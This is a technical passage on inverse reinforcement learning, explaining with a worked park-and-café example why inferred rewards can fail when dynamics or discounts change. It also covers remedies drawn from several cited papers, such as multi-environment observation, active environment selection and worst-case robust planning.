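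Kim and colleagues prove that each new demonstrator either shrinks the set of possible reward functions or leaves it unchanged. Even when nobody behaves nearly optimally, the set can come close to the one that an optimal demonstrator would give. This requires every reward function that would make the best policy look bad to be ruled out by at least one demonstrator's limit. Methods that maximise the probability of the data have no such guarantee, because they tend to give high rewards to whatever people do often. Kim and colleagues constructed examples in which an entropy method and a method based on ranking the demonstrators both kept a fixed error, however small the new method's error bound became.

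Like the feasible set for an optimal demonstrator, this set includes uninformative reward functions, so the observer again needs a rule for choosing among them. The limits must also be high enough. If the observer allows the impatient walker a shortfall of only 0.3, the observer will conclude that h is at most 1.44 and exclude the true value of 2. Setting the limit too high avoids this mistake but leaves more reward functions in the set. To set it well, the observer has to know roughly how much the walker loses by going to the café, which depends on the reward the observer is trying to infer.

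## Inferred rewards that fail in a changed environment

An observer with the right behavioural model can still infer a reward that fails in another environment. Even with unlimited data on a Boltzmann-rational walker, the inferred reward is guaranteed to rank every policy correctly only in the environment where the observer watched her. But people often infer rewards to use them under new conditions, as in the Danish car tax study that Rawat and Rust cite. An error that made no difference under the old conditions can then matter a great deal.

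### A jammed gate and a new discount

Suppose the park gate jams, so the action "go home" leaves the walker in the park at this step and every later one. Her true reward for staying there is 0, so the park's return falls from 1.8 to 0 and the café is the best outing.

While the gate worked, nobody saw what happens when "go home" fails, so an inferred reward of 2 for the action, whatever its outcome, fitted her behaviour perfectly. With the gate jammed, this reward function gives 2 at every step, which makes the value of the park 0.9 × 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 18. A machine that uses it sends her to the park, with a regret of 1.

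This error is a redistribution over next states. Potential shaping alone would have done no harm. With a potential of 2 in the park, the shaped reward is 1.8 on entering and, as before, −0.2 for each extra step there. The discounted rewards for the extra steps add up to 0.9 × (−0.2) / (1 − 0.9) = −1.8, so the park's return is 0, as it should be. Skalse and Abate prove that scaling and shaping preserve a person's preferences under any dynamics, as long as the discount stays the same.

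When the discount changes, shaping causes the failure. Suppose the gate works but gamma drops to 0.4. The park's true return is then 0.8, as it was for the impatient walker, and the café is better. The reward shaped for a gamma of 0.9 still gives 1.8 for entering the park and 0 for the way home, so a walker who maximizes it still chooses the park. The regret is 0.2.

The table gives the park's return under four reward functions that were indistinguishable in the original outing. The café's return is always 1.

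| Reward function | Original outing | Gate jammed | Gamma at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Pays 2 for "go home", whatever follows | 1.8 | 18 | 0.8 |
| Shaped, with a potential of 2 in the park | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Shaped, but pays 0 for "go home", whatever follows | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The reward in the last row has both errors. Many algorithms produce such rewards because they let the reward depend on the state and action but not on the next state.

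### Why a small change can reverse the ranking

Skalse and Abate prove that these failures are general. If a behavioural model cannot detect redistribution, and none of the three standard models can, then after any change in the dynamics, even in a single state, the observer can no longer be sure of finding the best policies. The reward functions that fit the old behaviour always include pairs that are opposite, or arbitrarily close to opposite, in the new environment. This holds whatever the true reward is, so assumptions about the true reward alone do not help. The same is true of a change in the discount, provided that the demonstrator's actions affect where she goes next.

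A tiny change in the environment can do so much damage because the hidden error can be of any size. Suppose the gate jams on 1 percent of attempts in the park where the observer watches her, and she tries again after each jam. Her true average reward per attempt is 0.99 × 2 = 1.98. A reward of 4 for getting home and −198 for being stuck has the same average, so it fits her behaviour equally well. In another park, the gate jams on 2 percent of attempts. The true average there is 1.96, but the inferred average is 0.98 × 4 − 0.02 × 198 = −0.04. The machine therefore sends her to the café, with a regret of about 0.8.

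In general, if the gate jams with probability p, adding p × X to the reward for getting home and subtracting (1 − p) × X from the reward for being stuck leaves the average unchanged. If the probability then rises by d, the average changes by −d × X. However small d is, a large enough X makes this change outweigh everything else in the reward, and reversing the sign of X reverses the ranking. Changing the discount has a similar effect, since a potential of X in the park changes its return under the new gamma by X times the difference between the two gammas.

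The rewards need not be extreme if the change is larger. Skalse and Abate describe a slippery grid on which a step to the right lands the agent straight to the right or on either diagonal, with equal probability. A reward of −1 for landing straight to the right and 2 for each diagonal averages 1, the same as a reward of 1 for all three. On dry ground every step goes straight, so a step to the right earns −1 under the first reward and 1 under the second.

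### How likely the worst case is

The theorems describe which rewards are consistent with the data, but few algorithms would infer a reward of −198 without a reason. If every reward must lie between −3 and 3, the extra jams can change the park's inferred return by only about 0.03, far too little to reverse its lead of 0.8.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general result of this kind. They study demonstrators who follow the maximum causal entropy model or similar ones, with rewards that depend on the state and action. When the observer has perfect data from one environment, the loss in another is at most

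(2 / eta) × D² × sin²(theta).

Here eta is a constant of the behavioural model, D is the largest distance between two reward functions that the observer considers possible, and theta is an angle that measures how much the two environments differ in which reward changes leave behaviour unchanged. Theta is small when the two environments have similar transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate put no limit on D, so the two results are compatible.

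Skalse and Abate also discuss replacing the worst case with a probable one, though they leave the details to later work. For example, if the true reward is likely to be sparse and the algorithm looks for sparse rewards, then any guarantee that holds among sparse rewards holds with the probability that the true reward is sparse. For now, the theorems are a poor guide to small changes when rewards are moderate, but a better guide to changes like the jammed gate, where an inferred reward of only 2 was enough to mislead the machine.

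### Watching in several environments

The most direct remedy is to see how the person behaves under other conditions. Suppose the observer also watches the walker on afternoons when she knows that the gate is jammed. With beta at 1, she goes to the café 51 percent of the time, to the museum 31 percent and to the park 19 percent. The logarithm of the ratio between park and café visits is −1, so the park's return is 1 below the café's, which makes it 0. If e is the reward for entering the park and b the reward for each step stuck there, then

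e + 9b = 0.

A reward of 2 for being stuck no longer fits, but the true values (0 and 0) and the shaped values (1.8 and −0.2) both do. The remaining ambiguity is harmless as long as gamma stays the same.

For rewards that depend only on the state and action, a second environment can remove shaping as well. Shaping adds the average potential of the next state, and this average differs between environments, so a change that is invisible in one is usually visible in the other. This is why the second demonstrator in the work of Cao and colleagues can settle the reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* analyses the conditions. With n states, the requirement for two environments is

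rank of [E − gamma × P0, E − gamma × P1] = 2n − 1,

where E is the matrix that assigns each state's potential to all its actions, and P0 and P1 average the potential of the next state under the two sets of dynamics. Each environment hides n independent changes to the reward. Adding a constant to every reward is hidden in both, and the condition says that nothing else is.

One person whose surroundings change over time can take the place of two demonstrators. But observing more environments does not reveal how people feel about things that no one's actions affect. If a walker enjoys sunny days wherever she is, her outings will not show it. This matters only when a machine has to decide whether she should move somewhere sunnier.

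Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour point out that the rank condition assumes perfect knowledge of the policies. They construct two environments with two states each, where the demonstrator earns 1 for being in the second state. Her actions have no effect in the first environment and only a slight effect in the second. The rank condition holds, but the reversed reward explains her behaviour almost perfectly, so a finite record of that behaviour may not rule it out. In a third environment, where she can choose to stay in the second state, she would earn more under the reversed reward by leaving.

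Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no condition with another angle, which measures how different the two training environments are. If both demonstrators are within e of optimal under the inferred reward, the loss in any environment is at most e / (c × sin²(angle / 2)), where c is a constant. For small angles, doubling the angle cuts the bound to about a quarter. With gamma at 0.9, rewards of up to 1 and an entropy weight of 1, one factor in the bound is exp(20), or about 485 million, though they stress that this is a worst case. In their test, two simulated demonstrators crossed a grid, one in a north wind and one in an east wind. Stronger winds made the two environments more different, and the inferred reward then worked better in a south wind and on a grid where the actions had switched meanings.

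### Letting the observer choose the environments

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the observer choose the environments in which the demonstrator acts, as when a psychologist rebuilds a mouse's maze. They consider optimal demonstrators whose reward depends only on the state, and separate two kinds of ambiguity about that reward. The first arises because multiplying every reward by a positive number or adding a constant does not change behaviour in any environment, so they treat it as a choice of units. The second arises because the observer has tried too few environments. More experiments can remove it unless the demonstrator is indifferent to everything, since she may then behave as though she had any preference.

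In the outing, the observer can learn a lot from a few experiments. Instead of offering vouchers, the observer can vary the dynamics by offering the walker a bus that goes to the park with probability q and otherwise to the museum. The bus has an expected return of 0.5 + 1.3q, and the café's is 1. At q = 0.5 she takes the bus, and at 0.25 and 0.375 she goes to the café. As with the vouchers, each choice halves the range that contains her switching point, so ten choices locate it to within 0.001. The switching point shows where the café's return lies between those of the museum and the park, which an optimal walker would never reveal in the original outing. Amin and Singh prove that a logarithmic number of experiments is enough if the observer can create any dynamics. If the observer has to choose from a fixed list, greedily picking the most informative environment each time is close to the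 best possible.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extends this idea to demonstrators who follow the maximum causal entropy model. The observer tries each available environment in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward, then always picks the environment where the demonstrator's behaviour depends most on the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. The loss across the available environments then falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. In a new environment, the loss has a second term, for parts of the reward that matter there but had no effect in any available environment. More demonstrations can't reduce this term. For example, if the gate never jams in any available environment, the observer can't learn the reward for being stuck.

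The experiments tested the method on random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Each observer saw 100 demonstrations from a set of ten environments and was then tested on 1,000 new environments. The table gives the largest loss among the new environments, averaged over 20 runs. Rewards transferred about equally badly between any two environments in the "evenly different" sets, while some pairs in the "unevenly different" sets were much more alike than others.

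| Method | Evenly different | Unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses environments from the start | 0.029 | 0.126 |
| Tries each in turn, then chooses | 0.029 | 0.136 |
| Tries each in turn throughout | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| Infers a reward in one environment | 0.182 | 0.244 |
| Copies behaviour from one environment | 0.151 | 0.200 |

Observing behaviour in several environments made the biggest difference when the environments differed evenly, and choosing which ones to observe mattered more when they did not. In the last two rows, a reward inferred in a single environment did worse in new environments than a direct copy of the behaviour, which weakens the old argument that a reward transfers better than a policy. However, when all ten environments revealed the same information about the reward, every method did about equally well on them. How much performance suffers therefore depends on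 how much the conditions change, as the bound with the angle suggests.

In a second test, the observer chose among 100 mazes with three goals. An observer who chose the mazes from the start did as well after 20 demonstrations as one who took them in turn did after 100. Many of the chosen mazes had no route to any goal. In an open maze of this kind, the demonstrator wandered at random, which showed that she had no preference among the squares she could reach.

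### Rewards that depend only on the state

If the observer has only one environment, it can instead restrict the form of the reward. Skalse and Abate note that their theorems may not apply to a restricted set of rewards. For example, if rewards cannot depend on the next state, no two differ by redistribution alone. The restriction helps only if the true reward belongs to the restricted set and the algorithm searches only within that set.

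In the outing example, an observer who assumes that each reward depends only on where the walker arrives has to attribute her pleasure at coming home refreshed to the park, giving the park a reward of 1.8, as described earlier. If the gate jams and every step in the park counts as another arrival, the park's return is 1.8 / (1 − 0.9) = 18. This is the same mistake as before, with the same regret of 1.

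The true reward fits the restriction if the state also records whether she is refreshed. Being home and refreshed is then worth 2, and being in the park is worth 0. Even so, the original outing cannot separate this from a reward of 1.8 for the park and 0 for being refreshed, because one always follows the other. The environment has to let her reach the states in different ways. Suppose she can also linger in the park for another step, and the observer sees that she leaves 1.22 times as often as she lingers. With beta at 1, leaving is then better by log 1.22, or 0.2. Let e be the reward for the park and a the reward for being home and refreshed, and suppose the observer knows that the café's return is 1. The two kinds of choice give

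e + 0.9a = 1.8 and a − (e + 0.9a) = 0.2.

Adding the equations gives a = 2, so e = 0. The observer now has the true reward and would keep her away from the jammed gate.

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine proposed in 2017, applies this restriction on a larger scale. It trains a policy to behave like the demonstrator and a classifier to tell the policy's steps from the demonstrator's. The classifier's score for a step combines a reward that depends only on the state with a shaping term. After training, the observer keeps the reward and discards the shaping term. The method's guarantee assumes that the true reward depends only on the state, that actions have deterministic outcomes, and that the states are connected in enough ways, a condition the original outing doesn't meet. GAIL, an adversarial method without this separation, did worst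 in the test with 1,000 new environments, with losses of 0.266 and 0.961.

### Choosing for the whole feasible set

When no further evidence is available, the observer can at least avoid relying on one arbitrary candidate. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose to choose whatever has the smallest worst-case loss over all the reward functions that fit the data. For planning in a new environment, this means finding the policy p that minimises

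the largest value of [highest J − J(p)] over all feasible rewards,

where J is the expected return in the new environment.

Suppose the observer knows every reward in the outing except b, the reward for being stuck, which could be anywhere from −1 to 1. With the gate jammed, the park's return is 9b, which lies between −9 and 9. Always choosing the park could lose up to 10 compared with the café, and always choosing the café could lose up to 8 compared with the park. The robust policy chooses the park on 44 percent of afternoons and the café on the rest, which limits the expected loss to 4.4 whatever b is in that range. Since b is actually 0, the regret is 0.44, which is lower than the regret of 1 from a candidate that favours the park but higher than that of always choosing the café. The limit also depends on the assumed range, and would rise to about 45 if b could be anywhere from −10 to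 10.

Lazzati and Metelli argue that the observer should compute this worst-case loss before acting, because a large value means the evidence is too weak for the task. They list planning in a new environment as one of several uses, but their algorithm handles a simpler one, estimating how strongly someone prefers one policy to another. It finds the smallest and largest differences in return between the two policies across all feasible rewards and reports the midpoint.

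In a small simulated example, a driver had unknown rewards for three kinds of object on a road, and the observer had six pieces of evidence about them. Under the rewards consistent with that evidence, the difference in value between two policies ranged from −0.62 to 1.02. The midpoint, 0.2, could be wrong by at most 0.82, while an estimate based on an arbitrary reward from the consistent set could be wrong by as much as 1.64. The true difference was 0.39, so the midpoint was fairly close. But because the range included both positive and negative values, the observer could not tell which policy the driver preferred.
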